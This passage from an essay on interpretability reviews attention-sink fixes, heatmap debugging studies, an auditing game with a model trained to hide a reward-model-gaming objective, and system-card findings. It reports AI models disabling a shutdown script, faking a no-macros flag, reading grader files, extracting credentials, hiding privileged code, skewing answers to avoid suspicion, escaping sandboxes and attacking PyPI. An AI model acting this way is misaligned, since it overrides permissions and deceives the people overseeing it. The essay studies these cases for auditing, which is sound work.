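| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate that cannot go below 0.5 left the sink almost intact but still gave nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. The researchers attribute this part of the gain to removing a limit in ordinary attention, which multiplies by one matrix to compute the values and by another after combining them. Two multiplications in a row can do no more than one, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. A gate between the two matrices removes this limit. A gate placed after both should not help, and it barely did, with a perplexity of 6.017.

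Another group had earlier arrived at a similar design after looking inside networks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues note that Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) used gates to remove extreme activations from smaller models, because these activations make it harder to store a model's numbers at lower precision.

Several companies have adopted the gate. Qwen3-Next uses it, and Sci-Tech Today's *Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Drops a 397-Billion-Parameter Bomb on the Open-Weight AI Race* reports that Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, uses gated attention in one of every four layers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model with a gate of this kind. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, also has one. The developers changed many other things in these models at the same time, so the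 benchmark scores don't show how much the gate contributed.

Attempts to reproduce the benefits have had mixed results. In *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (2026), a related gate lowered perplexity from 6.790 to 6.759, averaged over two training runs. *LT2* (2026) reports a small but consistent gain from gating in models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the effect on attention sinks in models with about a million parameters, but results from such small models are weak evidence about large ones. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that other methods of handling the sink reach a similar loss without the extra memory that the gate needs during training.

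### A gate predicted from the explanation

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), Qiu, Huang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on gated attention, used the explanation to design something new. They argue that extreme activations are useful to the network because of normalisation, a step that divides an activation by its typical size (the root mean square). Normalisation leaves the activation (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged because its typical size is 1. If the last number is 10 instead, the typical size is about 5.1, and the other three numbers shrink to about 0.2. The network can therefore use one large number to shrink all the others.

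If that is right, removing the large numbers should harm training. When the researchers capped a model's activations at 100, training failed. With gated attention, a model could train with a cap of 10, though its loss was slightly worse. The researchers then predicted that a gate after each normalisation step would let the network control the scale directly, so it would no longer need the large numbers.

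The new gate reduced the largest activation in a 2-billion-parameter model from about 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss. In two larger models that already had gated attention, the average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 41.73 to 43.11 in one and from 52.71 to 54.79 in the other. Almost 40% of the second gain came from a single mathematics benchmark.

This is better evidence for interpretation than gated attention itself, because the explanation came first and the researchers built the gate to test it. But a simpler gate, with one setting for the whole activation, reduced the extreme values about as much and hardly improved performance. The finer control seems to have mattered more than reducing the extreme values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) also found, in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, that models can predict text equally well without either attention sinks or extreme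 activations, so neither is necessarily a fault developers need to fix.

### Induction heads and tests of recall

Interpretation can also influence design by showing which ability a new architecture needs. Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which let a transformer continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In an example from *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024), the text is

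a c b d e c

and the right continuation is "b", because "b" followed "c" the last time. A transformer can do this with two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the one after it, so the activation at "b" records that the previous token was "c". At the final "c", the later head looks for a token with that record, finds "b" and copies it to the output.

*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) describes how, when induction heads form during training, the loss drops noticeably and the model suddenly becomes much better at learning from examples in its prompt. This drew attention because it suggested that an architecture without a similar ability would be a poor language model.

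The concern applied especially to state-space models, which use less computation than transformers on long texts. They read one token at a time and summarise everything so far in a state *h* of fixed size:

*h*ₜ = *Ah*ₜ₋₁ + *Bx*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the current token's activation. In early versions, *A* and *B* were the same for every token, so the model could not adjust what it kept based on the token. A transformer can look back at "b" when "c" appears again, but a state-space model must already have stored the pair.

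*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) turned this into a test that needed little compute. The researchers trained two-layer models on 5,000 short artificial sequences, replacing attention with different modules, and checked whether the models could recall the right token. Existing state-space models did poorly, so the researchers designed a layer, H3, to store tokens and compare them. H3 came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity on web text. Researchers later ran a similar test on the Mamba architecture, whose updates depend on the current token.

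Researchers have since made the tests harder. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes one in which the model reads an artificial phone book and must return the number for a given name. The original task is still in use. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) proves that a model whose state is a single number can solve it at any length if its gate depends on the state. If the gate depends only on the current token, the model cannot always solve a version with three possible tokens and a length of five. Practical models have much larger states, so this result shows a difference between the two designs but not which one a developer should choose.

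The work on induction heads added evidence that this kind of recall matters for language, which gave developers a reason to design for it before paying for a full training run. They could have tested recall without knowing about induction heads, since researchers were already using artificial memory tasks in the 1990s.

### Would trial and error have found the same designs?

Even in these cases, much of the work was trial and error. Darcet and colleagues tried between 0 and 16 registers, and Qiu, Huang and colleagues compared several forms of their gate. Researchers are also more likely to publish an internal observation that led to a better network than one that led nowhere, so these few successes cannot show how often the approach works. None of these teams measured what they would have achieved by putting the same effort into trying more designs.

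Some explanations also came late. In November 2026, well after companies had adopted gated attention, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) still called it an open question how the gate selectively suppresses the sink, and offered a mathematical account. Developers had not needed this explanation to adopt gated attention, but a late explanation can still be useful if it predicts something new, as the one behind the normalisation gate did.

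Registers are the best evidence that trial and error would not have been enough. On ImageNet, they raised DINOv2's accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%, left DeiT-III's at 84.7% and lowered OpenCLIP's from 78.2% to 78.1%. A developer who tried extra tokens and looked only at these scores would have had little reason to keep them. The large improvement was in finding objects, which Darcet and colleagues knew to test because they had seen what was wrong with the attention maps.

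## Does the feedback help people find faults they would otherwise miss?

Darcet and colleagues used attention maps to find a weakness in DINOv2 that its accuracy scores had not revealed. But no second team examined the same network without the maps, so nobody knows whether researchers would have found the weakness without them. Researchers can test whether a tool helps people or AI agents find faults by planting a fault in a network, asking them to find it with different tools, and comparing the results.

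### Judging dog classifiers with heatmaps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They looked at photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's prediction and a heatmap for each. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

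One model worked normally. The participants also saw four faulty cases:

- a model that had learned from images with random labels
- a model whose last layer had random weights
- a working model applied to breeds it had never learned
- a model that had learned from images in which each breed had its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and a canyon for beagles

The photographs for the model with the spurious backgrounds had those same backgrounds, so its predictions would have looked mostly right. The heatmaps were the main evidence of the fault.

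Each rating concerned one of three kinds of heatmap: plain gradients, integrated gradients, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. These were the median ratings for three of the models:

| Model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |

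Participants firmly rejected the model trained on random labels, the one with a random last layer and the one applied to unfamiliar breeds. They mostly cited the models' wrong predictions as their reason and rarely mentioned the heatmaps, so they could probably have rejected these models without heatmaps.

The spurious backgrounds were a better test of the heatmaps, and the results were mixed. Most participants said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but their ratings of the model still varied widely, and some recommended it. With integrated gradients, the average rating was 3.05 for the spurious-background model and 2.81 for the working model, so those heatmaps did not help people prefer the working model.

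The heatmaps did contain evidence of the fault. In a separate test without participants, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. It could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when the pictures contained no animals. The researchers compared the heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with masks built from each method's heatmap of the background alone. The similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. A developer who already suspected the background could have used these heatmaps to confirm the suspicion, but the participants had to form it themselves and then decide how much it mattered.

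The heatmaps were much less informative for wrongly labelled training images. Adebayo and colleagues found that an image's heatmap looked much the same whether the network had learned the wrong label or the right one. Influence functions seemed more promising in a small trial. When the researchers ranked training images by how much each one influenced the network's loss on that same image, as Koh and Liang had done with spam, they had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find a mislabelled image.

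The study had no group that judged the models without heatmaps, so it can't show exactly how much the heatmaps helped. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people may rely more on heatmaps in a task they know less about. Most people can tell a pug from a Chihuahua, but they couldn't tell whether a diagnosis from an X-ray is wrong. But they might also not know which part of the X-ray should matter, so the heatmap would be harder to judge too.

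Heatmaps also helped people less than researchers had hoped in other experiments. Adebayo and colleagues cite one by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), in which heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output on new images.

### A language model with a hidden objective

A language model can be harder to examine than a dog classifier because it can learn to give misleading explanations of its own behaviour. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams of researchers investigated a model with a planted fault of this kind. The experiment was a larger version of the game Olah's team had played with image networks.

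The fault concerned reward models, which score outputs in reinforcement learning. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that described these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.

The model also exploited errors that this second stage of training had left out. The behaviours were connected only by the model's information that they all earn high scores. This is good evidence that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, rather than just 47 separate habits.

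At first, the model's answers readily revealed its objective of getting high scores, which would have made the investigation too easy. The researchers therefore trained it never to give high scores as a reason for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise answers that do.

The four teams knew nothing about how the model had been trained. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team had no access to the data. After a period of open investigation, every team learned about one of the 52 behaviours. The teams then had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. The researchers who had trained the model graded the answers.

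Three teams attributed the behaviours to errors in reward models and identified the 52 errors. The team without the training data failed. Anthropic calls access to the data crucial, but only one team lacked it, and that team could also have failed for other reasons.

The teams used several methods that required no interpretation tools. They chatted with the model and noticed oddities such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, which the model explained as adding depth of flavour. When they asked it to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also began a response for it, written as private notes about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued the notes by adding reward models to the list.

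Some teams used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to see which features were active. A researcher on the most successful team found the relevant training data this way in only 90 minutes. The researcher's prompt described the assistant as "an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", and one of the features active on this prompt responded to training documents about errors in reward models.

All three successful teams made their breakthrough when they found those documents. They could then get the list of errors by reading the documents or by questioning the model about the subject.

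Anthropic also describes a method that makes the model write both sides of a conversation. Training had taught the model to keep its objective secret when writing the assistant's messages, but not when writing the user's. In one conversation, the "user" eventually asked directly about the hidden objective. A developer could try this without access to the model's activations, on any chatbot that can write the user's messages.

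### Could a text search have done the same?

Semantic search with the same prompt was just as good as the SAE at finding the incriminating documents, even though the SAE had seemed to reveal information missing from the model's answers. Semantic search ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. Anthropic tried it because the prompt, a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviours, was similar in meaning to the documents, which also discussed unintended behaviour in AI systems.

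The SAE had an advantage over semantic search in an example with a different starting point, where a developer notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and wants to know why it is there. Semantic search with the recipe as the query returns other recipes. The SAE features that were active while the model wrote the recipe included some for cooking and some for errors in reward models. The researchers turned the reward-model features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

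The SAE could therefore lead researchers from a behaviour to a subject with no obvious connection to it. It also gave them features to intervene on, which a list of similar documents does not provide. However, a developer who had noticed several oddities might have thought to search for "unintended behaviour", and would then not have needed an SAE. Anthropic concludes that the experiment does not establish whether interpretation is useful for audits in practice.

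### Auditing agents without the training data

Four teams, three of which succeeded, are too few to compare tools. AI agents can repeat the same audit many times with different tools. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such agents to test whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, help find the hidden objective.

In an earlier experiment, Bricken and colleagues gave agents an SAE. The agents could succeed when the SAE was trained on the same data as the faulty model, including the invented documents, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. This suggested that the SAE might be working as a complicated way to search the training data.

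Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both the SAE and the NLA on general data without the invented documents. They used agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the original auditing game. The agents could talk to the faulty model and, in some conditions, also use the SAE, the NLA or a search of the training data.

To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model had learned about errors in reward models as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd behaviours. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a fixed set of rules, which the researchers had adjusted until Claude's grades matched their own on 22 reports.

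Anthropic reports that when agents had no access to the training data, they succeeded in 12% to 15% of their audits with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretation tools. SAEs did not reliably improve the success rate, whether or not the agents could search the training data.

In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read NLA descriptions of the activations throughout the model's response. Some descriptions connected the behaviour to "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but no clear feature for errors in reward models, so it could help the agent describe the behaviour but not explain it.

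A success rate of 12% is low for a single audit, but agents can try again. If the audits were independent, at least one of ten would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

With a success rate of 3%, the chance that at least one of ten audits succeeds would be 26%. Estimates like this are probably too high, because repeated audits by the same agent may fail for the same reason. The developer would also have to recognise the right report, since most of the ten would be wrong. That could be feasible here, because a correct report would lead to clear tests, such as asking the model what it knows about reward models or suppressing the relevant features.

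Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the middle of the model, where they knew from earlier research that there was a feature for errors in reward models. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular behaviours, but not their connection with reward models. A developer investigating an unknown fault would have to choose a layer without this knowledge, or pay to train NLAs for several.

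The NLA also started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already held traces of the invented documents. The comparison is still fair in this respect, because a developer would build an NLA the same way for a real audit. But starting from a copy may mean that the method works best on things the model can express in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

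NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. They mainly helped the agents connect behaviours they had already noticed with the reasons behind them. This experiment gives developers little reason to use NLAs if they need a list of everything a model does wrong.

### Why less training data made the search easier

Surprisingly, agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search the data from every training stage. The pretraining data contained the invented documents, while the later data contained examples of the model learning to act on them.

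Agents with access to all the training data seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from the later stages of training, and they mostly searched there. Agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" or something similar, and found the invented documents almost immediately. These documents described the errors in plain language and presented them as research from the University of Oxford, so there was little left to interpret.

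In this condition, NLAs brought no improvement, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest they were almost a distraction from the search. But when agents had data from every stage, an NLA raised the success rate. Its references to reward models may have corrected the agents' assumption about where to look, though the researchers do not test this explanation.

It would make sense for a developer with access to the training data to search every stage of it before training an NLA. But the search did well because somebody had written down the cause of the fault in words that an auditor would think to use. Anthropic notes that a real fault might come from extremely rare data, or from no particular data at all. For such faults, the 12% to 15% success rate is more relevant than the much better results with a search tool.

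### Plain probes and sparse autoencoders

A simpler method may be better when a developer knows what to look for, which the investigators in the auditing game did not. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well SAEs and plain linear probes detect requests for harmful help.

The researchers expected a probe that uses SAE features to do better than a plain probe on unfamiliar prompts. A plain probe uses every number in an activation, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE features should have fewer chances to do so, especially if those features correspond to real concepts in the model.

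The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different collections. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to bypass a model's safeguards, and the test used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. The researchers also created harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request or repeat it in capital letters. A probe that only recognised dangerous words would get these wrong.

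The plain probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained a plain probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This probe did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. A developer who wants to monitor a chatbot for harmful requests should therefore start with a plain probe, which also takes less compute.

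The SAE was useful in a different way, because its features revealed accidental differences in format between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the final comparison, which also helped the plain probe, since it might otherwise have learned to detect the brackets. The comparison therefore slightly understates the SAE's contribution, although Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found the differences without it, given more time.

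Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could identify spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets about as well as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but lost their advantage whenever the researchers worked hard to find a strong alternative. Other studies that compare a new tool only with a weak alternative could be misleading for the same reason.

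The evidence for SHIFT has a similar problem. In the test, people removed gender-related SAE features from a classifier that predicts professions from biographies. Sam Marks, who helped develop SHIFT and also worked on the auditing game, says that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. He takes this as a sign that the test was easier than he had thought, so he is less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated spurious correlation.

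Prompting and fine-tuning also often did better than steering on AxBench. For example, the simplest way to make a chatbot mention a subject more often is to ask for that in the prompt.

AxBench tests how well a method controls a model, not whether it helps people find faults. In the auditing game, the researchers changed the features that represent errors in reward models to test whether they caused the model to add chocolate to a recipe. A prompt telling the model to leave out the chocolate would also have changed the recipe, but would not have shown why the model added it.

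### Fixed tasks and open-ended search

Smith and colleagues' results, together with negative results from other groups, led their team to give SAE research a lower priority. One commenter pointed out that the researchers had chosen the concept of harmful intent themselves, and that the model might represent a slightly different concept. An SAE feature for the model's version would then do worse on the researchers' labels, but could better predict the model's behavior. The commenter suggested testing whether the features predict if the model will refuse a request.

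Marks has a different objection to probing as a test of SAEs. Even if an SAE separated a model's concepts perfectly, a probe that used a few of its features might not generalise better than one that used the whole activation. He thinks a fairer test is to have people read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use, as in SHIFT.

Nanda replied to Marks that developers care about detecting harmful requests, so it counts against SAEs if plain probes can do this and SAEs can't. He also thought the size of the gap was a bad sign, because it meant that either the SAE had failed to capture the right concept or the model had no single concept of harmful intent to capture. But he agreed that most of the good results with SAEs came from discovery and suggesting hypotheses, and said the auditing game had made him more interested in such tasks.

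Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a similar position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It considers SAEs powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, but when researchers know what they want to study, it recommends collecting examples of it and using simpler methods.

This is a reasonable way to reconcile the results, but the evidence for its claim about discovery is thinner. Researchers can test the detection of harmful requests on thousands of labelled examples with a clear score. The evidence on discovery comes from the auditing game, where semantic search matched the SAE from one starting point and failed from another, and from the agents' audits, where the SAE did not help. In the same discussion, a researcher thought SAEs could still suggest hypotheses, but said it was unclear whether they did so better than methods that need no access to a model's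 activations.

Marks expects most of the value of interpretation to come from a different kind of problem, in which developers know what they are worried about but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model might answer a question with what it represents as true or with what it predicts the user believes, and these answers are the same whenever the user is right. Without enough examples where the answers differ, developers could not train a reliable probe to distinguish the two behaviors, but they might still distinguish them by finding out which features the model uses.

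A sceptic in the discussion doubted that developers would often be in this position, since they might be able to create suitable examples if they put as much effort into that as into interpretation. None of the tests described here settles this, because none gave both approaches the same time and money.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers plant faults so that they know the right answer when they grade the results. But a planted fault may be unusually easy to find. Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text, and the model in the auditing game had learned from documents that described its fault in detail. Anthropic warns that developers can't expect a small part of the training data to fully explain what is wrong with a real model.

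*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects more generally that models built for such experiments are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that won't appear elsewhere. The team still values the auditing game as a test of whether researchers can understand what is happening inside a model, but asks for stronger justification for projects that use constructed models.

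A planted fault can also be harder to find than a real one. The researchers trained the model in the auditing game to conceal its objective, so the teams could not simply ask what it was. Many real faults are not concealed, so simple methods may be enough to find them.

In the Google team's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through mathematics problems on a computer and saw a message that the computer would shut down if it asked for the next problem. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script so that it could finish, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like an AI system trying to preserve itself.

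The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time, so they ended the investigation without examining its activations. An SAE or an NLA might have led to the same explanation, but only after much more work.

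That approach depends on the written reasoning being informative. It would have been less useful for the model in the auditing game, which had learned to leave out the real reason for its behaviour. So developers have more reason to look inside a model when its output may be misleading, though they may not know this at the start of an investigation.

Tests on ordinary behaviour have been less encouraging than tests on planted faults. None of the interpretation tools that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tried helped agents predict the effect of editing a prompt. This is a different task from finding a fault, so the result does not contradict the agents' audits. But it suggests that a tool's success on planted faults is a poor guide to how well it will explain ordinary behaviour.

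Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by reusing natural faults whose causes developers have already confirmed. For example, they could give new teams the early version of Claude that answered English messages in Russian, without telling them about the mistranslated training examples. Some teams would have an NLA and others only a text search, and the researchers could compare each team's explanation with the known cause. The harmful compliance in Olmo 2 would suit outside researchers better, because Ai2 publishes the training data and the intermediate models.

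## How do developers use this feedback in practice?

AI companies find natural faults whenever they train a new model, and some publish what they learned by looking inside it. The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which describes its tests of each new Claude model in a document called a system card. These accounts describe what the researchers found in much more detail than what they changed as a result.

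### Scanning training transcripts for unusual features

In reinforcement learning, a model that is rewarded for cheating learns to cheat more. Developers want to notice this during training, but a run produces far more transcripts than people can read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a scan that uses the model's internal features to choose which transcripts to read.

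The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They used pairs of contrasting texts to pick out features for deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). At intervals during training, they sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation would have been in the top 1% of a reference set.

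A threshold like this flags some transcripts even when nothing is wrong. If 100,000 training transcripts all resembled the reference set, each feature would still flag about 1,000 of them. A deception feature can also be active because the model is reading an article about deception or writing dialogue for a liar. Anthropic used Claude to group the flagged transcripts and removed the groups with innocent explanations like these. Researchers then read the most worrying groups.

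In one flagged transcript, the model searched the computer for files that specified how its task would be graded, and found them. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another flagged transcript, the model couldn't complete a task in a web browser with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands directly.

A third case shows how the scan could lead to a repair. The model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug in the training setup had left it without the deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active while it considered this. The solution was valid, so a check of the result would probably have found nothing wrong. But Anthropic worries that rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong could teach it to ignore other restrictions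 too, much as training on bad car advice can make a model misbehave in general.

The obvious fix is to supply the missing tool. Anthropic writes that it sometimes mitigated training problems that the scan had found, but doesn't say which transcripts led to these fixes. It never used the feature activations as a direct training signal, so training put no direct pressure on the model to evade the scan. The company later ran the same kind of scan on Claude Opus 4.7.

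In the first two transcripts, the suspicious commands were visible in the text, so an AI reader with no access to activations might also have flagged them. The guilt feature is a better argument for the scan, because emptying a file looks harmless.

### The script that declared it used no macros

Claude Mythos Preview also wrote a script that used macros (shorthand for longer sequences of instructions) although its task forbade them. The blogger akulakov points out a variable in the script, "No_macro_used=True".

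Anyone who read the whole script could see that this was false, but not why the model had written it. The model might have added the variable to fool a program that checked for macros, or it might have added the variable while it still intended to follow the rule. In the first case, a developer would urgently need to fix the reward, because training may be teaching the model to deceive its graders. The second case would be a more ordinary coding mistake.

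A description of the model's activations could help developers judge whether a deception was deliberate. Anthropic reports that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) showed Mythos Preview internally considering how to avoid detection on a training task where it cheated. Such a description supports deliberate deception, but NLAs also invent claims, and a false statement in a script could easily prompt a description about deception. Anthropic does not report changing the training as a result of this case.

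### Destructive actions and cover-ups

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions without permission, such as changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. To find out what influenced this behavior, Anthropic's researchers cut transcripts of real coding sessions just before the destructive step. They had the model continue from that point many times while they steered it in different directions.

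Steering towards calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or a cautious or perfectionist character had the opposite effect. Even without steering, the directions for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones in similar transcripts. Few developers would have predicted this, and it could affect the character they try to give a model.

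Another result is a reason to be cautious about simple repairs. In one session, the model couldn't sign a code change because it lacked the credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points.

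The researchers tried both suppressing and strengthening this feature, and each change reduced the model's search for credentials. Suppressing it led the model to attempt the task by ordinary means, while strengthening it made the model stop and refuse more often, calling the task unsafe. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. A developer who assumed the feature simply caused bad behaviour, and trained the model to activate it less, might therefore weaken the refusals too.

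The researchers also examined what training had changed. They gave the truncated transcripts to the pretrained model and the finished one, and compared how often each went on to misbehave. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user wanted had increased the most, while concealment and destructive actions had decreased modestly. These changes were difficult to trace to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases, a plain text search for key phrases or commands found training data that had reinforced very similar behaviour.

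The steering experiments helped explain the behaviour, but the researchers used the text search to find something they could correct. Anthropic believes these actions are much rarer and less severe in the final version, but it does not credit the internal analysis for the improvement.

In a few transcripts, the model also hid what it had done. In one case, it lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed this code to disable itself afterwards, and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The NLA described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. This internal evidence contradicted the comment's plausible explanation, so the researchers learned something they could not have learned from the transcript alone.

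Interpretation methods added less in a case where the model had been told not to read certain database records. Its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. The model submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". This written reasoning was enough to reveal the cover-up. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, which supports the view that it first saw the answer by accident. Anthropic has not observed cover-ups like these in the final version, but again does not describe a specific fix.

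Different readouts can also seem to conflict. After a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script, the model left a place for the user to add it instead. Features for secrecy and breaking rules were active, but the NLA descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking that the model was getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. A developer who saw only the features could easily have concluded that the model knew it was misbehaving.

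### The audit of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Before a release, developers also use internal readings to judge how much to trust their other tests. In automated audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, and in most of these the model did not mention it. In ordinary coding sessions inside the company, NLA descriptions indicated such awareness in only 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. The difference between the two rates is more informative than either percentage, because a probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the NLA.

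In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that outputs expressing suspicion of a test were more common from both than from any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and that the company draws on interpretability research along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

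In one test, Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, but a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppressing the model's representations of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, would help show how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

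Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low. It is hard to tell from this how much the evidence from the model's internals counted, or whether worse evidence would have delayed the release. Zvi Mowshowitz raises a similar objection to the biology and cybersecurity assessments in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, where he asks what results would have changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic could answer that question for internal readings too by setting a threshold before the tests.

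### What the cybersecurity investigations relied on

In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given it access. Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and used credentials stolen from a security company to enter a database.

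The company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other case of similar or worse severity. The scan needed only stored text. Scanning the models' activations would have required running the models on the transcripts again, unless the company had also saved the activations.

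To explain the incidents, Anthropic read the models' written reasoning and reran the events from chosen points in a simulated environment, sometimes after changing the transcript. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in the reruns, Mythos 5 classified its tools' outputs as coming from real systems only 1% of the time and as simulated 72% of the time. It did not address the question in the rest. But when other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same outputs in isolation, they classified 79% of them as real.

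The evidence was therefore clear enough for the model to recognise, but it usually failed to recognise it while pursuing its goal. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. When the researchers told Mythos 5 directly that its actions affected the real internet, it never carried out the PyPI attack.

These findings come from text and reruns rather than activations, so they leave open whether Mythos 5 recognised that a system was real when it wrote that the system was simulated. Its activations may have represented the system as real, which would make its written reasoning a false justification, or the goal may have kept it from recognising the evidence. To check, a developer could train a probe on examples of real and simulated systems and apply it where the model dismissed the evidence. If the model did represent the system as real, the developer would have a reason to monitor that representation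 during later tests.

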